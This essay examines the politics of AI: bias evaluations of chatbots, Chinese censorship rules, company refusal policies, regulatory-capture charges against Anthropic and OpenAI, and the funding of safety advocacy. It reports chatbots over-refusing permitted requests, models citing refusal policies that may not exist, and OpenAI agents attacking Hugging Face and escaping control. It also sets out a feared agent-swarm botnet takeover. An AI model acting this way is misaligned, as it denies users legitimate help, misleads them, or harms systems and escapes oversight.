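The perception of slant is hard to dismiss when Democrats share it. But the study measured how answers seemed to readers, and an accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favor one party, so it would be a mistake to train a chatbot until every answer struck everyone as neutral.

In autumn 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests for political bias, using AI models as graders. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five phrasings per topic ranging from "liberal charged" to "conservative charged". GPT-5 thinking scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for faults such as stating political opinions as its own, covering only one side, or refusing without good reason. The new GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones, whose worst scores were 0.107 and 0.138.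 Emotionally charged liberal prompts biased the answers more than emotionally charged conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any sign of political bias. That percentage is of all answers, and most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and spreadsheets. If one answer in a hundred concerned politics (an invented figure), up to 1% of the political answers could be biased.

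Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts that made the same request from opposite sides, such as essays for and against a policy. A model scored well if it put equal effort into both. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses, including its own. On a sample, GPT-5's even-handedness verdicts matched Sonnet's 92% of the time, which makes simple favouritism less likely. A bigger problem is that Anthropic gave its own models hidden instructions to be even-handed, but gave none to GPT-5 and Gemini. Anthropic acknowledged that such instructions can appreciably affect the result.

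An independent study, *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), found that closed models, which only their makers can inspect, scored markedly higher on cultural progressivism than downloadable ones. But when the models sorted news articles by politics, they often labelled neutral articles left-leaning, whereas a reader with a left-wing bias would be more likely to label them right-leaning. The researchers concluded that a single left–right score isn't enough to measure a model's politics.

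Tests of political bias in chatbots differ in how they treat refusals. Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes for *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly declined to answer, which Brookings treated as a guardrail against politicisation that was hard to get around. OpenAI's test counts an unjustified political refusal as a form of bias. Both positions make sense, because a chatbot keeps nothing from the user by declining to say how it would vote, but it does withhold information if it won't explain why other people vote as they do.

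### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". They ban content that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as obscene content and content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

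The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. An official who calls for "AI *anquan*" may mean a reliable product, protection against hackers or the stability of the state, and an English translator has to choose between "safety" and "security". A Western critic who suspects that "safety" is code for political control would be right about some of the official documents that use the term.

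A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 turns the law into requirements that engineers can test. It lists 31 risks, and the first group is violations of core socialist values. Others include discrimination, leaked trade secrets and breaches of privacy. A company must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The company must also keep at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects that include China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A chatbot that refused every question about the government would therefore fail.

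The Chinese model DeepSeek accepted 80% of the prompts from Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, the same share as GPT-5. But DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, another Chinese model, were the only models that refused to explain the arguments for a view. All of those refusals concerned subjects that are sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of the Uyghurs, Taiwan and Xi Jinping's consolidation of power. Greene and Shapiro found that DeepSeek also resisted writing posts that accused China of destabilising the Middle East.

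DeepSeek's chatbot suppresses material in more than one place. In January 2025, users of the app reported that it began an answer and then erased it, which suggests a separate filter. A 2025 audit by Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, cited by Greene and Shapiro, compared the reasoning DeepSeek wrote before answering with its answers to 646 politically sensitive prompts. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. DeepSeek publishes its models, so anyone can run one without the app's filter, but any suppression the model learned in training remains.

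### Weapons, hate speech and falsehoods

A rule against helping with cyberattacks blocks working instructions, which do the same damage whatever the user believes. Users who think the rule is foolish can still say so, and can even ask the chatbot to help them argue the point. China's rule against undermining state power blocks opinions, and it protects the people who wrote it from criticism. A sceptic can tell the two sorts of rule apart by repeating a refused request with the politics reversed. The chatbot should refuse to write malware whether the target is a left-wing or a right-wing charity. A rule concerns opinion if the chatbot will write a poem mocking one president but not another.

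Rules that stop chatbots from helping with weapons can also restrict lawful speech. A chatbot may refuse to tell a biology student how a virus enters a cell, and a government could invoke "national security" to block facts that embarrass it. These are reasons to keep such rules narrow, though narrow rules do not suppress political views.

Hate speech is a harder case because it does harm by influencing opinion. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues judge company rules by Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds states, not companies. Article 19 requires restrictions on speech to be clearly written, serve a legitimate aim such as protecting other people's rights, and go no further than necessary. They also draw on the Rabat Plan of Action, United Nations guidance that distinguishes between criminal incitement, speech that may justify a civil penalty,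 and speech that is merely intolerant or uncivil. The plan lists six factors for deciding whether speech is criminal: the context, the speaker's standing, the intent, the content, the size of the audience and the likelihood of harm.

A chatbot has little information about who is making a request or how the text will be used. A request for a rant against immigrants might come from a novelist or from someone organising a mob, and a private conversation has no audience yet. It is easy to defend refusing to write a call for violence against a group, but harder to defend refusing to argue for lower immigration, which is ordinary politics. Companies have to make editorial choices about the material in between, and they could at least publish those choices in plain terms, but few do. Seven of the eight companies had rules on hate speech, but none said clearly what harm the rules were meant to prevent,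 and only Mistral gave a definite list of protected groups. DeepSeek's rules simply ban content that is "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar".

Rules against misinformation carry an added risk that the rule-maker may be wrong or too sure of itself, as Facebook was when it banned claims that Covid-19 was man-made. Human rights law doesn't allow a ban on a statement merely because it is false. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues usefully distinguish between correcting a user and refusing to write what she asks for. If someone asks whether the virus leaked from a laboratory, the chatbot should give the best evidence it has, and telling her she is mistaken doesn't suppress her speech. If she asks for a post arguing that it leaked, the chatbot needs a better reason to refuse than doubt about the claim. It would have one if she asked for a fake notice giving the wrong date for an election, since that could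 cause particular people to miss their chance to vote.

### How companies have responded

Companies have mostly conceded that their models refused too many requests. Meta said Llama 4 refused fewer than 2% of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier model. Google said it had worked to reduce refusals of harmless requests. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced "safe completions", a training method that focuses more on whether the answer would be safe than on whether the request looks suspicious. A model trained this way can respond to a question about explosives by explaining the general chemistry without giving quantities.

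OpenAI's other answer is to give users more control. The company's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes settings for tone and style, and feedback sessions with groups from across the political spectrum. The settings help a user who dislikes being lectured, but they don't help her find out what a model won't say.

Users cannot reliably find out why a chatbot refused a request by asking it. In the Oversight Board's tests, some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, such as Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, but then wrote flyers against Trump and King Charles. The policy a chatbot cites may therefore not exist. The Board wants companies to tell users when a refusal results from a law, a government request or the company's own policy, and to name the country concerned.

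## Do AI companies warn of danger to promote products or shut out rivals?

Some of AI companies' warnings probably help them sell their products, but there is little evidence that they made up the danger for that purpose. Several of their leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell, and most large developers have fought strict AI laws instead of asking for them. A narrower and more plausible suspicion is that a company can believe its own warnings and still write rules that suit it.

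Critics suggest three motives. A company might advertise the power of its product by saying how dangerous it is. It might talk about a future catastrophe to draw attention away from what it is doing now. Or it might want regulatory capture, in this case rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

### Danger as advertising

Alexander summarises the supposed sales pitch as the claim that an AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough for your business. The timing of some warnings adds to the suspicion. Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The Dossier had described the company's warnings as a "commercially useful version of AI Doomerism" that could help hype the sale.

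On 30 November Amodei published a plan to limit the use of AI to improve AI. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The rise doesn't show that investors were responding to a warning of danger, because the same essay also made an ordinary sales claim. Amodei wrote that Claude was helping Anthropic replace software it used to buy from others, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported.

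A warning about a model's dangers can also advertise its abilities, as when a company says its model is alarmingly good at hacking. Restricting access then makes the product exclusive. Anthropic at first offered its Mythos model only to selected partners, and *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, cites an analysis that accused AI firms of a record of overstating security risks to justify such restrictions. Amodei says that Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026, held back general release until June while it built safeguards, and probably gave up much of a lead of several months. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces his statement in full. Both accounts could be right, since a delay can reduce sales and still improve a company's reputation.

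A company that says it may lose control of its model is telling customers that its product has a defect. A bank would not want to process loans with an AI agent that might break into another company's computers. David Sacks, one of Anthropic's harshest critics, made a similar point, writing that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably.

In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz gives another reason to doubt that the warnings are marketing. He writes that AI companies discourage current employees from talking publicly about extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, so the most worried feel they have to resign first. A company using fear to promote its products would probably encourage those employees to speak. This isn't decisive, because a company might want only its chief executive to deliver the warnings.

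### Drawing attention away from the present

The charge that AI companies warn of future danger to distract from present harms comes mostly from the left. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers. From 1953 the tobacco industry answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about how their products might one day end civilisation. In 2023, when European politicians were negotiating a law that covered discrimination and deepfakes, this talk made present harms look small and the companies look like the only people able to handle the technology.

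Kayser-Bril's best evidence is that executives who signed a March 2023 letter calling for a moratorium on new models did not follow one themselves. Musk signed it and started xAI the same year. But neither Altman nor Amodei signed, so this is weak evidence about their companies, the two that critics most often accuse. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret plan and thinks it more likely that executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it.

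His comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. He points out that even the nuclear industry, which knows about catastrophic risk, always played that risk down. If frightening the public were good business, some earlier industry would presumably have tried it. Whether talk of extinction has pushed present harms aside is a separate question, which depends on what the public and lawmakers paid attention to.

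### Baptists and bootleggers

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the capture charge its best-known form in 1983, using the example of laws in some southern American states that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because they had no legal competition that day. The two groups didn't have to meet or agree on anything, and a politician could please both while citing only the Baptists' reasons.

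Andreessen applied this model to AI in his June 2023 essay. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of "government-blessed AI vendors", protected from start-ups and from free models that anyone can download. He thought the bootleggers usually win, and cited banking, where reformers demanded new rules after the 2008 crash and the biggest banks ended up bigger. His argument may still be right, but he has a financial interest in it because his firm invests in AI start-ups.

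Federal meat inspection is an older case that shows the model's limits. The large Chicago meatpackers had supported inspection since 1891 because it helped them sell to Europe, according to *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, in the partisan newsletter Malone News. When Congress extended inspection in 1906, the packers mainly fought over who would pay for it. They got the government to pay for the inspectors, while smaller competitors had to meet the new requirements. Whatever the packers' motives, someone deciding whether inspection was a good idea would still have to find out how dirty the meat was.

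AI also fits the model imperfectly. Yandle's bootleggers kept quiet and let the Baptists preach, whereas Amodei preaches and sells at the same time.

In October 2025, Sacks accused Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had written about his fear of AI, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. After years of covering corporate spin, he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagree about what AI is.

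People on the left share Sacks's suspicion but draw the opposite conclusion about regulation. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (Noah, 2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed and warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. If companies are trying to shape the rules in their own favor, a government can either have no rules or write them without the companies.

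### What a rule costs a small company

Whether a law shuts out small companies depends on how legislators write it. As an invented example, suppose complying with an AI law costs every company $5 million a year. A company with $50 million in annual revenue would spend 10% of it on compliance, while one with $50 billion would spend 0.01%.

Now suppose the law covers only companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The small company pays nothing and the large one still pays $5 million, so the law slightly favours the newcomer. A company that has just crossed the threshold would start paying $5 million, but that is about 1% of its revenue and unlikely to ruin it.

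California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses a similar threshold for its main duties. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would cover developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The budget condition would cover a rich newcomer that hadn't sold anything yet.

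A revenue threshold doesn't fit a law that requires a government licence before a company can release a dangerous model. A model that can help someone make a virus is just as dangerous when a company of 40 people built it, so the regulator would have a good reason not to exempt small companies. The small company would pay its 10% and also have to survive the wait for approval on much less cash, while its large rival went on selling last year's models.

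The charge of regulatory capture is therefore strongest on licensing. In May 2023, a month before Andreessen's essay, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI had more rivals by then, so a desire to keep them out would have given him more reason to support licensing. But a different president had also made regulation unpopular in Washington, which may explain why he changed his position.

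### Alexander's reply

Alexander thinks the stories about corporate plots are "clearly false", and he gives three reasons.

Alexander says that experts who don't work for AI companies are just as worried. He cites a survey of researchers, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both began warning the public in 2023. He also lists people who risked their own money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Money can also bias people toward reassurance. Alexander points out that Yann LeCun, who shared computing's highest award with Hinton and Bengio and isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

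This is a good answer to anyone who says the companies invented the danger, but not to Andreessen, who already assumes that many of the people giving warnings are sincere. He could count everyone on Alexander's list among the sincere believers, whom he calls Baptists.

The second reason is that company leaders gave these warnings before they had companies. Amodei debated the risk of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky in October 2013, when he didn't work in the technology industry. In a 2017 interview, as an OpenAI employee, he worried about an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and hoped to make them cooperate. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before he helped found OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence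 was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

These dates rule out the idea that Amodei invented the danger for a share sale. Hedley's 2017 proposal is especially strong evidence, because it closely resembles what Amodei asked for in September 2026 and was made before Anthropic existed.

Early sincerity doesn't rule out later self-interest. In 2013 Amodei had no company to protect. He now believes that AI is dangerous, that Anthropic should build it, and that Anthropic does more good if it stays in front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals copy a successful company's safety practices, and copy a leader's more readily. He may well be right, but acting on this belief means doing what his shareholders would want anyway, and nothing he said in 2013 is evidence for it. Liron Shapira, an AI safety commentator,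 made much the same point in a 2025 video debate. He accepted that Anthropic's staff are worried but called the company hypocritical, because by building AI it makes it seem acceptable for anyone to do so. A listener can reasonably trust Amodei more when he says AI is dangerous than when he says who should build it and under what law.

Alexander's third reason, that a plot like this would be "incredibly dumb", is a good one. Warnings of catastrophe attract regulators, and they have helped bring about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence. They could also hurt a company in court, because a chief executive who had predicted a disaster in print would struggle to convince a jury that nobody could have foreseen it.

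But the warnings also benefit the companies. Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because of its reputation for responsible practices. That reputation is worth a lot of money because AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. The strategy wouldn't have looked dumb in 2023, when few people expected Congress to consider a ban.

### What the companies did about AI laws

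A company's actions are better evidence of its motives than the essays it publishes. If large developers wanted strict laws to keep out competitors, we would expect them to have supported such laws when they had the chance.

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Musk supported it. Anthropic first asked for amendments to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred, then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it.

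SB 53, a milder successor, makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it became law in September 2025. OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. Amodei says Anthropic wanted a stronger version and that supporting the bill was politically risky. The risk is believable, since Sacks attacked the company within weeks. But Anthropic was already publishing most of what the law required, so the law itself placed little new burden on it.

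The companies also disagreed about pre-emption, where a federal law overrides state laws. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years, with no federal rules to replace them. Lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft pushed for the ban, and OpenAI had already asked the White House for pre-emption. Amodei publicly opposed it. The Senate rejected the ban, but in 2026 Leicht's *The Flood* still described pre-emption as the industry's "long-standing ask".

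Most large developers have behaved like ordinary companies that dislike being regulated, which is strong evidence that the industry as a whole is not frightening people to get strict laws. OpenAI changed course in September 2026, when it called for mandatory national regulation and endorsed four California bills. Anthropic supported regulation earlier, so the charge that it seeks regulatory capture has to rest mainly on the kind of regulation it wants.

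In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that under the bill the government could have blocked a model only for a danger that was both foreseeable and imminent, and that threatened to kill or severely injure more than 50 people or to do over $1 billion of damage. The danger had to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to ask a federal judge to suspend the model, and no other federal agency could have halted it. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

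If an evaluator found that a model could help a skilled team build a virus in about a year, the danger would be foreseeable. But a judge might well decide that it wasn't imminent, and the model would then stay on sale.

Anthropic's draft bill infuriated safety advocates. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that it arguably made it harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was, and that it read as though Anthropic's business interests had won out. But in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. The same article accuses Anthropic of contradicting its June statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong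 federal law". The draft contradicts that statement only if it was not a strong law, as its critics argued.

The draft fits Hashim's account of regulatory capture much better than Sacks and Andreessen's. Sacks and Andreessen expect a company like Anthropic to ask for harsh rules that crush start-ups, but the proposal behind this bill did not cover small companies. Hashim complains that a company wrote gentle rules for itself and tried to replace stricter ones with them.

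Anthropic conceded some of this. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said in a statement that pre-emption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that the company would revise the language. Mowshowitz reprinted the statement in another post, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing in an essay that federal law should mainly be a floor, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz quotes these passages and strongly agrees with them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The next bill that Anthropic shows to Congress will be better evidence of its intentions than Amodei's essay.

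### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, set off most of the argument in autumn 2026. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

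He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. He wasn't asking anyone to stop training models. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

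Sacks answered the next day in a post that Townhall (2026) reprinted. "You guys are the frontier," he told Amodei and Altman, so they should slow down without asking anyone's permission. If they refused until they got the regulation they preferred, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

The challenge is fair, because someone who says a product may kill everyone should be willing to lose some money over it. But it ignores the reason for wanting an agreement, which is that if Anthropic slows down alone, OpenAI takes its customers and the dangerous models arrive anyway. According to Lawfare, Anthropic had already said that it expected to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Sacks believed the two companies were so far ahead that they could settle the matter between themselves, and wrote that the simplest way to avoid building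 superintelligence was for them to "agree not to build it". Such an agreement between competitors is the kind that raises antitrust concerns, but in the same post he told them to stop pretending that they needed relief from antitrust law.

Both companies have since slowed down a little. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It is also trying out a 14-day wait before anyone uses a new leading model to make the next generation more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that Anthropic also released two new frontier models in November. A company afraid of falling behind would be likely to choose a shorter wait than it wants the law to require, whether or not it is sincere.

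Amodei's November plan would let the authorities block a company from releasing a model, and from training it or using it internally. That is much closer to licensing than SB 53 is, so the charge of regulatory capture applies more strongly to it. The plan would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A start-up far behind would be unaffected until it started to catch up, which is when a leading company would most want it held back.

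### The antitrust objection

American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as illegal regardless of the justification, including simple agreements to produce less. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a promise to "collectively slow capability development" could be treated as automatically illegal, in which case a safety motive is unlikely to make it lawful. Companies that do safety research together but set their own timetables would be in a much better legal position.

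Amodei said the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that when companies ask for regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time, "all of my alarm bells go off", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere competes with Anthropic, objected to a small group of commercially aligned companies writing the rules behind a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety. But by October AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

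Several current and former officials from both parties think existing law already allows cooperation on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. If OpenAI learns how its agents escaped, it can probably tell Anthropic today. According to the article, the statement doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. The officials are right about sharing information, but Amodei is also asking for this kind of coordination, which the law may well forbid.

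A joint slowdown could make the companies money. Each spends billions of dollars on training because the others do, and if all of them spent less, none would lose customers to the rest. Companies can make this kind of agreement while working together on a good cause. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* recounts how European carmakers cooperated on technology to clean up exhaust fumes, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about $1 billion by the European Commission. A slowdown carries a risk for the leaders that an ordinary cartel wouldn't, because companies outside the agreement can use the time to catch up. The leaders can avoid that risk if a law binds everyone near the frontier, and Amodei has called such regulation the most effective way to slow down.

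Someone who wanted a cartel and someone who feared a catastrophe could therefore ask for the same legal waiver. Its terms would matter more than the motives of the people requesting it. If it let companies compare safety test results, with officials present and no discussion of prices or customers, it would be of little use to a cartel. If it let three companies agree on release dates in private, they could use it to protect their profits, even if all three sincerely feared a catastrophe.

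## Who pays for AI safety advocacy, and who pays for the campaign against it?

A few very rich donors fund much of AI safety advocacy, while AI industry investors and executives fund much of the campaign against it. The two groups overlap, because two of the biggest safety donors were early investors in Anthropic. Both sides have bought a lot of attention, but there is little sign that either created the public's unease about AI.

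### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that the public's distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of think tanks and charities that rich effective altruists fund. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

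Sacks drew on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that want strict regulation of AI or a halt to it. She traces much of their money to four men: the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, who is in prison for fraud. She complains that audiences rarely hear about these connections. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) criticised a documentary that presented the campaigner Tristan Harris as a moderate without mentioning that his organisation had received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction.

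The figure of $1 billion comes from adding up grants. In a post on X, saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt started with two existing totals, $500 million and $883 million, and added a cryptocurrency gift that both had left out, which the Future of Life Institute had converted into $665 million. This brought the totals to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. By December 2024 Weiss-Blatt was using a total of $1.6 billion, which included the same gift and about $780 million from Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's grant-making organisation, now called Coefficient Giving.

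That is a believable estimate of what donors have given to reduce extreme risks, but it includes technical research as well as publicity. Open Philanthropy had spent $336 million on that research, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). The $665 million was a gift to a single institute, which could leave it unspent for years.

If anything, the total is now too low. Coefficient Giving estimates that donors gave $9–15 billion to fight climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security that year. Coefficient was arguing that the field is short of money, so it had no reason to overstate the funding.

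The New York Post later reported a larger but less useful figure from the Bull Moose Project, a political group, which claimed that a network of donors around Coefficient had spent $5.9 billion. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls the article deceptive and quotes a passage that puts the share for candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at about a tenth. Coefficient has also long funded unrelated work such as malaria prevention.

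The public mostly doesn't fear what the donors fear, which suggests that donors did not manufacture the public's fear of AI. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment with 3,467 British adults in which extinction was the harm that made people least willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. Both findings come from people who would have preferred a different answer. The essay also reports that PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped the project.

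### What the safety money buys

Funding can still get a message a much larger audience. ControlAI's own YouTube videos got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, but one video it paid another creator to collaborate on got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supports online creators for eight weeks, during which 60% of what they post must be about AI's effects on society. Open Philanthropy gave $7.5 million to the educational YouTube channel Kurzgesagt, by Weiss-Blatt's count.

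People who accept advocacy money don't always agree with the funder. ControlAI sponsored the YouTube star Hank Green's science show, but Green told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leaned toward thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us".

Donors also support journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays the salaries of reporters who cover AI at outlets including NBC News, Bloomberg and The Guardian. The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* says much of Tarbell's money comes from Open Philanthropy, and accuses it of buying frightening coverage. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter that reports critically on the AI industry's political spending.

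Tallinn gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Alexander Muse, a commentator hostile to the movement who writes on X as Amuse, lists grants the fund recommended in 2025. They include $516,000 for Encode AI, which works on AI legislation, $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, run by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo.

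The critics' best example of concealment is Humans First, an "America First" group that organised a day of protest against data centres. According to The Dossier's *The New Republic Says I'm an AI Zealot*, effective altruists in San Francisco set it up, made conservatives its public face and kept control. The Dossier says a columnist who defended the group accepted that effective altruists had fostered it, but said they had then handed it over. Even if they did hand it over, a conservative who joined would have wanted to know who started it.

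Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Critics infer that donors pay for warnings to raise the value of their shares, but some of the groups these donors support want to ban superintelligence, which would presumably make Anthropic much less valuable. A more likely danger is that the money makes advocates too gentle with AI companies. Kokotajlo told The Philadelphia Inquirer that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose anything that would hurt the companies much.

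The problem could soon grow. Pirate Wires' *Meet Effective Altruism's New Kingmakers* estimated in August 2026 that share sales by the AI companies could release well over $100 billion that shareholders had pledged to good causes. Some effective altruists are uneasy about this too. Another essay on their forum, *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, raises the concern that Anthropic's people will soon fund the organisations meant to oversee it.

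### Is METR independent?

Most of this argument has centred on METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they are. In September 2026 Amodei named it as an example of the outside evaluators he wanted inside AI companies. A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive the sort of access employees have, and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

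Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, raised $71 million in six months and says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or from their employees. Its funders include Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, as well as organisations linked to effective altruism. But the companies give it access to their models and a large amount of free usage, and it could not do much of its work without this support.

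The most popular accusation is that METR ultimately relies on Moskovitz's Anthropic shares. The writer Kevin Bass made it in an X post that drew nearly 5 million views, and Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats it without checking it. Moskovitz and his wife did have Anthropic shares, which they moved to a nonprofit. Forbes put the holding at up to 0.8% of the company, worth over $7 billion at its valuation in May. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit. Coefficient's chief executive says the shares did not literally go to Coefficient, but one of Coefficient's co-founders, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Amodei's sister Daniela, another Anthropic co-founder.

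The shares could corrupt METR's work only if its staff softened a report to protect the wealth of a foundation that might then fund them. That could happen, but it is an indirect threat to METR's independence.

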